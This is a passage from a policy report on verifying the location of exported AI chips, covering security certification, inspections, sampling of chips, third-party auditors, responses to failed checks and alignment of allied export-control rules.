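where d is the private key and everything except k and d is public. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate d. Infineon's code took slightly different amounts of time to compute k⁻¹ for different values of k. Roche opened a device, held a probe near the chip for a few minutes and worked out k from its radio emissions, using about $11,000 worth of equipment.

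Roche counted about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations over 14 years that missed the leak. If each had independently had even a 5 percent chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would be under 2 percent. More likely, the evaluators shared the same blind spot and relied on one another's results, which Common Criteria allows when a new product contains an already certified part. Many certificates can therefore represent far fewer independent examinations. For an AI chip, a regulator would do better to pay one team with new methods than to collect another certificate of the same kind. CNAS suggests that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency look into rewards for people who report flaws in AI chips. Such rewards would attract teams with new methods.

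The random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG failed at the level of the standard. NIST published it in 2006, and the NSA had written it. The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. It outputs most of the digits of s × Q and calculates its next secret from s × P. If whoever chose the points knew a number e for which P = e × Q, then

> e × (s × Q) = s × P

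so that person could turn one output into the next secret and predict everything afterwards. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities to try, a trivial task for a computer.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. NIST removed the method from its standard only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had renewed the suspicion. Certification offered no protection, because laboratories checked that products followed the standard, and a product had to use the suspect points to pass. The tests were also poor at checking whether products followed the standard. In 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, discovered that a bug had made their certified version of the generator unusable. Apparently nobody had ever tried to use that version, which had passed every required test.

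An outside panel that reviewed the affair in 2014 told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Export-control features would raise the same suspicion among foreign buyers, since the US government would benefit from a weakness in them. If BIS or an intelligence agency wrote the location standard alone, a buyer in Malaysia might distrust even a flawless design. Publishing drafts openly and including co-authors from other countries would help reduce that distrust.

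### Makers on the committee

Chip makers have a different conflict of interest. They bear the cost of a strict standard and can gain from delaying it. But they also know the hardware best, so a standard written without them would probably contain impossible requirements or miss real weaknesses. CNAS notes that the Open Compute Project's members include almost every large semiconductor and computing firm, and it proposes developing the export-control standards "in collaboration with industry". Industry groups have asked for standardisation to come before any mandate, which could delay a mandate for years if the standards committee has no deadline.

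A company can weaken a standard without opposing it. It might propose that the standard assume the data centre is physically secure, count only software attacks, or require testing of a "representative configuration" that the company selects. Each proposal sounds technical, but would stop the test from showing whether the chip can resist a smuggler. A regulator could guard against this by writing the threat model itself and inviting industry to comment on the rest. It should also publish who proposed each change, and give votes to laboratories, academics who research attacks and foreign governments as well as chipmakers.

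Makers also have influence over testing, because they choose and pay the laboratory. The 23 FIPS laboratories Lawlor mentions include some "first-party" ones, which belong to the companies whose products they test. A laboratory that often finds problems may lose customers to one that doesn't. BIS could assign laboratories at random, pay them from a fee on licence applications, and occasionally send the same chip to a second laboratory. At $200,000 per evaluation, repeating one in five would add about $40,000 to the average cost, which is small compared with the value of a single server shipment.

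### Updates after the certificate

A certificate covers a particular version of the firmware, and makers keep changing firmware. Government cloud providers faced this problem in 2026, when NIST moved all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous standard for cryptographic modules, to "historical" status on 21 September. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, acknowledged that many replacements were still awaiting certification. It let providers without a certified replacement keep the old module or switch to the new one before it was certified, but told them to record an open vulnerability in either case.

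An AI chip would face this choice far more often. If a maker releases new firmware every three months and each full certification takes a year, it will have issued four more versions by the time the first is certified. Allowing only certified firmware would leave chips running versions with known flaws, but allowing any update would let a maker change the location check the day after passing.

Certification schemes already partly address product updates. FIPS 140-3 has shorter routes for small changes and security fixes, according to Lawlor. EUCC lets evaluators assess a maker's process for issuing patches, and SESIP includes secure updates in its requirements. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes how NIST is also trying to automate part of its validation work. Automation suits repeated tests of algorithms and documents, but it is unlikely to replace a person who looks for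 new ways to steal a key.

For location checks, the size of the certified part matters most. If the program that signs replies is separate from the rest of the firmware, and the other firmware cannot read its key or alter its code, the maker can update everything else without changing the program's fingerprint. BIS could then compare the fingerprint in each signed reply with the certified one. When a security fix changes the program, BIS could accept the new version for, say, 90 days while the laboratory reviews the difference. After that, it could fail any chip still running uncertified code.

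## Checking chips after they are installed

A certificate for a chip design stays valid whatever happens to the chips sold under it. Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur buys 2,000 certified chips and sells 100 of them to a broker, who ships them to China. All 2,000 still match the certified design. The certificate can't show whether anyone has resold a particular chip, opened it or replaced it with a replica, so somebody has to check the chips themselves.

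BIS checks exported goods through post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and being used as declared. Such visits are rare. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong for these checks, or roughly 1 in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald thinks BIS probably makes very few routine checks of AI chips.

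### On-site inspections

Avellar and Grunewald set out how an inspection should run. Before the visit, the company sends the inspector its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, logs showing the chips arrived, and the names and credentials of the staff who will guide the visit. On site, the inspector picks a random sample of chips, compares their serial numbers with those reported to BIS, and takes photographs that record the time and place. A written report then lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

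All this assumes the inspector has a list of the chips that should be there, and BIS often lacks one. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from how many it has now. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only data centres in the "validated end user" programme, which lets approved sites import chips without individual licences, must keep such logs and report twice a year. An inspector without a list can still notice a large discrepancy, such as a building too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

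Inspections are expensive, and their reliability depends on how well the inspector can identify a chip. A serial number on a sticker is easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first screening, then confirming the result with a signed attestation from the powered-on chip, which takes longer.

### Directed video walkthroughs

An auditor can inspect a data centre remotely through a directed walkthrough, in which an employee carries a live video camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack, find a chip with a given serial number or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. The code helps show that the video is live, and the camera adds a signed record of the time and place.

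Software can now replace a live picture with a generated one, which Avellar and Grunewald consider a significant threat. Unpredictable requests from the auditor make this harder but don't rule it out. The employee could also cheat without AI, by walking through a similar-looking hall in another country while a transmitter feeds the camera false satellite signals. And because the auditor can't touch anything, a good replica looks like a real server.

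Fixed cameras reduce the employee's control over what the auditor sees, especially if each camera is in view of another. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with purpose-built cameras in tamper-indicating containers, which are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary security camera that can prove its identity, but could not confirm that it also records its location. Video seems most useful as a cheap way to follow up on an odd result from another check.

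### Random return requests

BIS could also draw serial numbers at random from a central register and tell the owners to send those chips to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and send them back.

This would add little to a data centre's normal work. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year, or nine in a fleet of 2,000. BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. But the register does not exist yet, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

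The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but a smuggler who still controlled the chip could fly it back from Hong Kong to Singapore in about four hours and hand it to a courier there. That would be much harder if the smuggler had sold the chip to a stranger in China. The owner could also put the requested serial number on a different chip.

Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests "high" for effectiveness, whereas Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET found that mail-in inspections fell short on security. The disagreement may depend on how the embassy checks the chip. Staff who only read the label would accept a relabelled chip, but staff who plugged it into a test server and asked for a signed reply would reject it unless somebody had copied the right key.

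### The replica servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme without naming the manufacturer. Super Micro said it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with the broker, a contractor (The Washington Times, 2026). All three are presumed innocent.

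Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. They also allege that the defendants and their partners filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, including for an audit in August 2025.

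They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before the inspection, the broker and another man used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, then repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

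If this account is right, an inspector who compared the stickers with a list could have found that every number matched. A signed reply from the chip would have been much harder to fake. The inspector would choose a box, have the server unpacked and switched on, connect a laptop and send the chip a random number to sign. A replica could not do this, because it has no working AI chip and no private key. If the chip was real, its signed reply and certificate would show which chip it was. Each chip has its own key, so staff could not relabel one working server and present it as several.

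The inspector would have to keep the server off the internet during the test. Otherwise a small computer inside the replica could pass the random number to the real server in China and return that server's signature. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by its physical characteristics, to avoid relying on a key that somebody may have copied. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

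Electricity can also limit inspections. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so an inspector in a warehouse could probably switch on only a few. But idle AI servers lose value quickly, so a buyer who leaves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes should have to explain why.

### How many chips to check

An inspector does not need to switch on every server. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each random check has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that 60 checks all do so is

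> 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The size of the fleet hardly matters. Sixty checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000, provided that the inspector draws them at random from the whole fleet.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
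| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling usually finds large losses but often misses small ones, so it suits an agency that mainly wants to break up large smuggling rings.

The result does not hold if the owner chooses the sample. An owner who has only 1,900 of 2,000 chips can show the inspector 60 or even 600 that are present, and the inspector has no chance of finding a missing one. The inspector also has no chance if all the missing chips are supposed to be in a hall that the owner says is closed for maintenance that day. Inspectors should therefore draw the serial numbers themselves after they arrive, and count a locked room as a failed check.

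Advance notice weakens checks in a similar way. Suppose an owner has two sites, each licensed for 2,000 chips, and has sold half of the total. Five random checks across both sites would have a 97 percent chance of exposing this. But with a week's warning of each visit, the owner could move the remaining 2,000 chips to the site about to be inspected and change the stickers. Signed replies or same-day visits to both sites would reveal the swap. BIS normally gives notice, however. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus, describes staff telling foreign governments, companies or both about pending checks. Nuclear inspections, as Rehman points out, are random or at very short notice.

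The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises a missing chip. If the inspector mistakes four out of five replicas for real chips, a 5 percent loss is as hard to find as a 1 percent loss, and 60 checks have only a 45 percent chance of finding it. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, where the real servers were already gone, a single test that a replica could not pass would probably have exposed the loss, while a thousand checks of the stickers might have missed it.

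Chips also tend to go missing from the same site. Suppose 5 percent of all exported chips are missing because one data centre in 20 is empty. Checking 60 chips at one randomly chosen site has a 5 percent chance of revealing that chips are missing, whereas checking one chip at each of 60 randomly chosen sites has a 95 percent chance. As with tests of network routes, the number of sites matters most, and visiting them is the main expense.

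### Inspections compared with location checks

CSET has tried to compare the cost of physical inspections with that of ping-based location checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each one what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best approach is probably a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections, which Feldgoise considers especially useful for following up.

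To calculate expected detections, the team had to assume how often each method detects a diverted chip, which nobody has measured in the field. Each of the ten million scenarios is a different combination of such assumptions. The result holds across the range CSET considered, but if the whole range is too favorable to pings, running more scenarios would not correct the error. Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that the scale of smuggling is very uncertain. The checks would also deter some smugglers by raising their costs, but in his view nobody can know how many.

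Other published figures suggest a smaller cost gap between inspections and pings. Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips, with more visits to larger sites, would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By these estimates, inspecting a fleet of a million chips would cost no more than pinging it. Inspections would cost $12.5 million for five million chips, while the cost of the network might barely change. Pings therefore have the cost advantage in a large fleet, but which method is cheaper in a small one depends on the price of a visit.

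Grunewald's cost estimate looks low. At 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, it works out to about $3,000 per inspection, including travel and the inspector's time. Grunewald calls the total an upper bound because auditors would look for cheaper methods, but a careful visit that includes unpacking and switching on servers could easily cost $10,000. That would raise the annual total to $8.4 million and make CSET's result less surprising.

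The cost of the pings should also include the site visits they cause. If false flags came from 500 different sites, visiting each one at $10,000 would cost $5 million, twice the low estimate for running the landmark servers for a year.

### Auditors accredited by BIS

BIS could not carry out this many inspections with its present staff. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods worldwide, and each million AI chips would require 840 visits, more than half that total. Lawfare also reports that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress approved a 23 percent increase in the bureau's budget for fiscal year 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, but AI chips are only a small part of what BIS monitors.

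Under the IAPS proposal that Grunewald describes, private companies would carry out the routine inspections. BIS would accredit them and approve their audit plans. An importer would have to hire one of them, either as a condition of its licence or in return for not needing a licence. The auditor would visit the data centres and report any evidence of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation.

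BIS has already used outside audits as part of a penalty. In a 2013 settlement described by the National Law Review, it suspended a company's fine on condition that the company hire an unaffiliated auditor to examine its exports. If the company did not deliver the results within 15 months, it could lose its export privileges for a year.

Under the IAPS plan, the importer both selects and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as when chip makers hire their own test laboratories. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* describes how supply-chain auditors have a reason to make audits less burdensome when the audited company pays them. Verbruggen (2022), in *Tort Liability of Private Safety Auditors in Global Value Chains*, notes that serious accidents have caused widespread doubt about the rigour of commercial safety auditors.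 Even an honest auditor may not be believed, a point Oxford Law Blogs (2019) makes about financial auditors. Regulators have tried to protect financial auditors' independence by banning some side business and making companies change auditors regularly.

BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. That would cover an auditor that skipped visits, but perhaps not one that made every visit and carelessly accepted replicas. The plan could partly address this by requiring the auditor to get a signed reply from each sampled chip and keep the records. The food safety article proposes making negligent auditors liable in court, but this would be awkward for export controls because a smuggled chip harms national security, and no private victim would have an obvious loss to claim for.

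The safeguards suggested for test laboratories would work better. BIS could assign the auditors, collect their fees from importers and repeat some inspections without warning. If BIS repeated 5 percent of 840 visits, it would make 42 visits a year. If one in ten of the auditors' reports were false, those 42 visits would have a 99 percent chance of covering at least one false report. BIS would have to return within days, because otherwise an auditor could say that the chips had left after the first visit.

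Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the programme. For a million chips, this may save fewer staff than it seems to, because nine or ten officers could make all 840 visits themselves if each made two a week for 45 weeks a year. The advantage of auditors would grow with the number of chips, since importers would pay for the extra visits. Auditors could also enter a data centre under a contract with its owner, while US officials may need the host government's help. The proposal looks clearly better than the present system if BIS chooses the auditors and repeats some of their visits. If importers choose the auditors and nobody repeats any visits, BIS would receive many more reports but would not know how far to trust them.

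### When a check fails

Most failed checks will have innocent explanations, so the owner should first get a chance to repair the chip. The June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act would allow "reasonable time" for this without saying how long. As a rough guide to what is normal, a site with 2,000 chips would replace fewer than one a month on average at the supercomputing centre's replacement rate. If failures were independent, five or more in the same month would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 months. An owner who says a chip is broken should be able to produce the chip or the maker's record of receiving it for repair.

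One workable sequence would be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One chip stops replying | The owner has 14 days to repair it or show where it is |
| The chip is still silent, or several fail together | A directed walkthrough or a return request, with 48 hours to comply |
| The owner refuses, misses the deadline or gives an unclear answer | An unannounced inspection, and no new shipments until it is complete |
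| An inspector finds a replica or a copied key, or a missing chip replies from elsewhere | No repair period, and an investigation opens the same day |

BIS already distinguishes checks that the officer could not complete, which it rates "unverified", from checks that found signs of a violation, which it rates "unfavourable". In both cases staff should add the buyer to an internal watch list. They also nominate the buyer for the public Unverified List after an unverified check, and open an investigative lead after an unfavourable one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 94 unverified and 38 unfavourable checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. A rule that applied only when diversion was proven would not have covered most of these checks.

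BIS has not always followed up. Of 642 checks selected for China and Hong Kong over five years, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 99 still open, 23 of which nobody had carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open more than a year. Staff had not opened a lead in five cases where one was due, and had left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13 cases. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because their software cannot send reminders. Location checks on a million chips would produce far more failures, so software would have to track the deadlines automatically.

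BIS also generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, by which time the chips would be close to obsolete. The quickest effective penalty is to halt shipments to the buyer while the question is open, which BIS can do without proving a crime. That gives a cloud company waiting for its next few thousand chips a strong reason to find the missing ones.

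## Keeping allied requirements compatible

BIS can halt shipments on its own authority, but most of the evidence for doing so comes from other countries. An auditor in a Malaysian data centre works under Malaysian law, and a German cloud company that sends BIS its customer list answers to German regulators. Those governments may also want their own checks. If each government designs its checks separately, a chip maker could face requirements that no single product can meet.

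### Where the rules could pull apart

Governments measure chips differently. The US measure, TPP, covers arithmetic on numbers of any length. The older international measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. A chip that does 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,000 × 8, or 32,000, well above the level at which BIS still presumes denial for China. If the same chip does hardly any 64-bit arithmetic, it scores close to zero on the older measure, and an ally that kept that measure would have no reason to track the chip.

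Two countries could also agree on which chips to cover but differ on what must be verified. Under the 2026 drafts of the Chip Security Act, the test is whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, such as China. Suppose Singapore wanted to know whether a chip was still in Singapore. Data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor can be within 30 kilometres of the city, which adds 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip through fibre. According to CSET, ping-based checks are accurate to about 32 kilometres at best, so a product that easily met the American requirement could fail the Singaporean one. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes early prototypes as accurate only to a few hundred miles, and warns that regulators will have to choose between false alarms and missed chips near borders.

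Another risk is that each government will require its own laboratory. BIS already requires a US-headquartered laboratory for chips sold to China. If six governments each required a domestic one, at $200,000 per evaluation, the total cost would be $1.2 million, or $12 per chip for a production run of 100,000. The maker could afford that, but it would worry more about showing its confidential designs to six laboratories, and about what to do if one failed a chip that the other five had passed.

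Differences in the rules on renting chips could undo the controls. Tang and Tran point out that if countries define remote access differently, or enforce their rules on it unequally, customers can move to foreign cloud companies or to American companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese company that could not rent 600 chips from one provider might rent them in a country where the rules don't depend on where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

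### One server in Johor or Frankfurt

The table uses the example of a server with eight advanced American-designed chips. A Taiwanese factory makes the chips, and another Taiwanese company assembles the server. The buyer is either a Malaysian cloud company in Johor or a German one in Frankfurt. The table assumes that the US defence bill becomes law with the June wording.

| Rule | Server in Johor | Server in Frankfurt |
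|---|---|---|
| US export licence | Needed since November 2026 | Usually not needed for a German-owned buyer |
| US chip security mechanism | From about December 2027 | From about December 2027 |
| US rule on remote access | Applies if the data centre provides too much capacity to Chinese-headquartered customers | The same |
| Taiwanese export permit | Needed if the server is on Taiwan's list of strategic goods | The same |
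| Permit to move the server abroad later | Malaysian permit for US-origin AI chips | EU licence if the server is on the EU's dual-use list |
| Data law | Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Data Act |
| Cybersecurity law | Malaysia's Cyber Security Act, if the site is critical infrastructure | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from 11 December 2027 |

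The clearest conflict is between US reporting requirements and EU data law, and it could affect a German cloud company with chips in Frankfurt. Under the June draft, Commerce could require companies to report each chip's location and current user. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand is not in itself a sufficient reason to send personal data abroad. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud companies to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data where that access would break EU or national law. A signed reply showing that a chip is in Germany should not cause a conflict, but a list of customers with named contacts and details of what each one rented might. The company could then have to break either the US reporting rule or a European rule.

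The two governments could avoid this by dividing the evidence. BIS would receive the chip's identity and timing records, while Germany's export control office would keep the customer list and answer specific questions about it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates a milder conflict. It will require makers to fix known vulnerabilities without delay, but if a US rule accepted only certified firmware, a chip running the fix would fail it until the new firmware was certified. A 90-day grace period for new firmware would solve this.

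A chip owner in Johor could face conflicting deadlines. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone exporting American AI chips to obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice. If the nearest repair centre is in Singapore and BIS allows 14 days to repair a chip that has stopped responding, the owner cannot lawfully send it there in time. BIS could accept the permit application as an explanation for the lack of response, as long as an inspector could visit and see the chip.

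### Export control clubs, old and new

The obvious forum for aligning allied requirements is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) to control. Each member then writes the lists into its own law. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that the arrangement has 42 member states and that China might apply, although it would need every member's consent.

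Wassenaar also changes its lists by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, a Russian veto on several additions led the EU and a growing number of states to adopt the blocked controls themselves. The other members cannot easily remove Russia because there is no expulsion mechanism and Russia would not vote for its own removal, according to an analysis reported by the trade journal WorldECR (2024). The members still meet, and *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a plenary in Vienna in December 2025.

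Even without the veto, Wassenaar would be a poor fit for location checks. Its members decide which goods to control, and have never had to agree on how to test a control built into a product. Much of the trade in AI servers also passes through Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan, which are not members.

Smaller groups have therefore become more important. In September 2024 BIS introduced a licence exception for countries with controls equivalent to its own on certain emerging technologies. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven like-minded countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. BIS could take the same approach to location checks by waiving some of its paperwork for any country that ran checks of equal strength, which would reward allies for their effort.

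Allies may lack the legal power to join in, and BIS may lack the staff to negotiate. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* seems to overstate the legal problem when it says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls on goods that Wassenaar does not cover. Japan is one of the eleven countries above, and the Netherlands has had its own licensing rule for some advanced chipmaking machines since 2023. But new controls do take both countries time and domestic political effort. The staffing problem is more worrying, since CSIS reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar, cut back its contacts with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

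### Recognising certificates, and the limit on it

More than 30 countries already accept one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Malaysia and Singapore are among the members that issue them. Taiwan is not a member.

Under the arrangement, members accept certificates up to evaluation assurance level 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets a "collaborative" protection profile. An international group of agencies, makers and laboratories writes such a profile, and the members endorse it. At level 4, evaluators test resistance to attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential. A level 4 certificate should therefore mean that the product resists the reseller's 13-point attack in the earlier example, but it would not show whether the product resists the state laboratory's 38-point attack. Members may also refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict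 with their own law.

The EU's own scheme, EUCC, covers higher attack ratings. A certificate at its top rating is valid in every EU country, which makes EUCC the better basis for a claim that a chip's key can resist attack by a well-equipped owner. Outside the EU, recognition requires an agreement between the EU and the other country. A US regulator could accept EUCC certificates as evidence on its own, but European regulators would not have to accept US certificates in return.

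### What trade law adds

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base compulsory product requirements on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or unsuitable for the purpose. No international standard for location checks exists yet. Because the agreement deals mainly with imported goods, it would apply more directly to a European rule on which chips companies may sell in Europe than to an American rule about exports.

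A government that ignored a future standard could invoke the security exception in the WTO's main treaty on goods. The exception lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could review whether such a situation existed. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to justify steel and aluminium tariffs, but the United States appealed to an appeals body that had no members, so the rulings had no legal effect. Trade law can give negotiators a reason to prefer an international standard, but it is therefore unlikely to stop a government determined to set its own.

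### China's wireless standard

In 2003, China published a national Wi-Fi security standard called WAPI and announced that all wireless equipment sold in the country would have to use it. China disclosed the encryption method only to a small group of Chinese companies, so a foreign maker would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, to build a compliant product.

American ministers protested, and Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. It published the encryption method in January 2006 and proposed WAPI as an international standard, but that year the national standards bodies that vote in ISO and the IEC chose a rival standard from IEEE. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved Wi-Fi phones only if they also supported WAPI. Makers added it to phones for the Chinese market, and the duplicate standard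 survived long after the international vote.

An allied buyer could have similar objections to a location check if only Nvidia and BIS knew how the firmware and landmark servers worked. Makers could tolerate WAPI once its method was published, because they could add it without handing their plans to a competitor. But they could satisfy both Wi-Fi standards only because each could be added without removing the other. A chip could likewise carry two programs that answer two governments' location checks, though this would give attackers more code to study. It could not satisfy both governments if one required replies to an American server and the other prohibited them.

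### What allied governments have done so far

Most relevant steps by allied governments concern shipments and buyers rather than chip features. The EU has come closest to a promise on features. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt "technology security requirements" in line with American ones. The statement did not mention location checks, and its wording is broad enough that the EU could meet the commitment by screening customers better. CSIS notes that EU member states, rather than Brussels, still enforce export controls, so a common European check would need the cooperation of 27 governments.

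Malaysia has addressed chip tracking most directly. In March 2025 its trade minister told the *Financial Times* that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia introduced the export permit in July. The permit covers chips that leave the country openly. It gives officials grounds to prosecute smugglers but no way to detect when a chip has been smuggled out.

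A minister told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that the country was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but would enforce multilateral ones. The same month, prosecutors there charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about where equipment would end up. Fraud is a crime in Singapore regardless of American rules, so a location record that proved a buyer had lied could help prosecutors even if Singapore never adopted the requirement that produced it.

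Taiwan added Huawei, the Chinese chip maker SMIC and about 600 other organisations to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and Britain added controls on some semiconductor and quantum technology in 2024. South Korea was not among the eleven countries that CSIS counted, but in December 2025 it joined Japan, Singapore and Britain in signing Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain. The declaration is not binding, but a location standard would need the agreement of several of its signatories.

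### Pressure or agreement

Congress is trying a more forceful approach to chipmaking equipment with the MATCH Act, which is aimed at companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on silicon. The act shows how the United States might treat allies that are slow to adopt location checks, though it does not cover those checks itself.

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would give American officials 150 days to persuade allied countries to restrict sales to China, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If an ally had not acted by then, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's exports. It could lift them once the ally adopted matching rules, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened those rules. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act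 Change Chip Controls?* explains that because the restricted machines all depend on some American technology, Washington can claim jurisdiction over them and threaten to cut off a company that disobeys.

Several European governments have opposed the MATCH Act. The Dutch government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported on 18 November (*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A Dutch minister also complained that it went too far (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). By early December the Dutch parliament had written to Congress to argue that the bill could damage the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting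 of trade ministers, where the EU's trade commissioner said that controls "must be agreed, not imposed" (POLITICO, cited in Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

The defence bill released on 8 December includes a softer version. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy.

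Allies sometimes yield to American pressure, but yielding can expose them to retaliation. CSIS acknowledges that the Netherlands and Japan restricted their toolmakers partly because Washington pushed them, although the Dutch toolmaker ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025. CSIS also links American pressure to the Dutch government's decision to take control of the chip company Nexperia. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

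Location checks depend more on allies' goodwill than equipment bans do. Lithography machines are enormous and few companies sell them, and an ally complies with a ban by refusing a licence. To track chips, an ally has to let inspectors in, host servers, share records and prosecute smugglers, year after year. A government that had agreed only under threat could do each of these things slowly. A shared protection profile would take perhaps 18 to 24 months, so an ally with a 150-day deadline could do little except copy the American rule.

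Buyers can also switch to other suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* compares the Chip Security Act with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control through its software. Cost was another reason. Data centres also have fewer alternatives to Nvidia than air forces have to the F-35, so the comparison is probably more useful for judging the risk over the next decade than over the next year.

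The MATCH Act's test for allied controls would be worth borrowing. The April text accepts controls "having the same practical effect" as the American ones, even if they take a different form. But American officials alone would judge whether the effect is the same, which is a weakness. For location checks, a joint panel could judge this using published test results.

### Four routes to compatibility

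| Route | Who must agree | What they must share | How one government could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements stated as outcomes | Regulators, on the error rates, deadlines and threat model | Test results | By rejecting another country's method as too weak |
| A shared protection profile | The agencies, makers and laboratories that write it, and the governments that endorse it | Little to write it, but the chip's design with a laboratory to use it | By withholding endorsement or adding national requirements |
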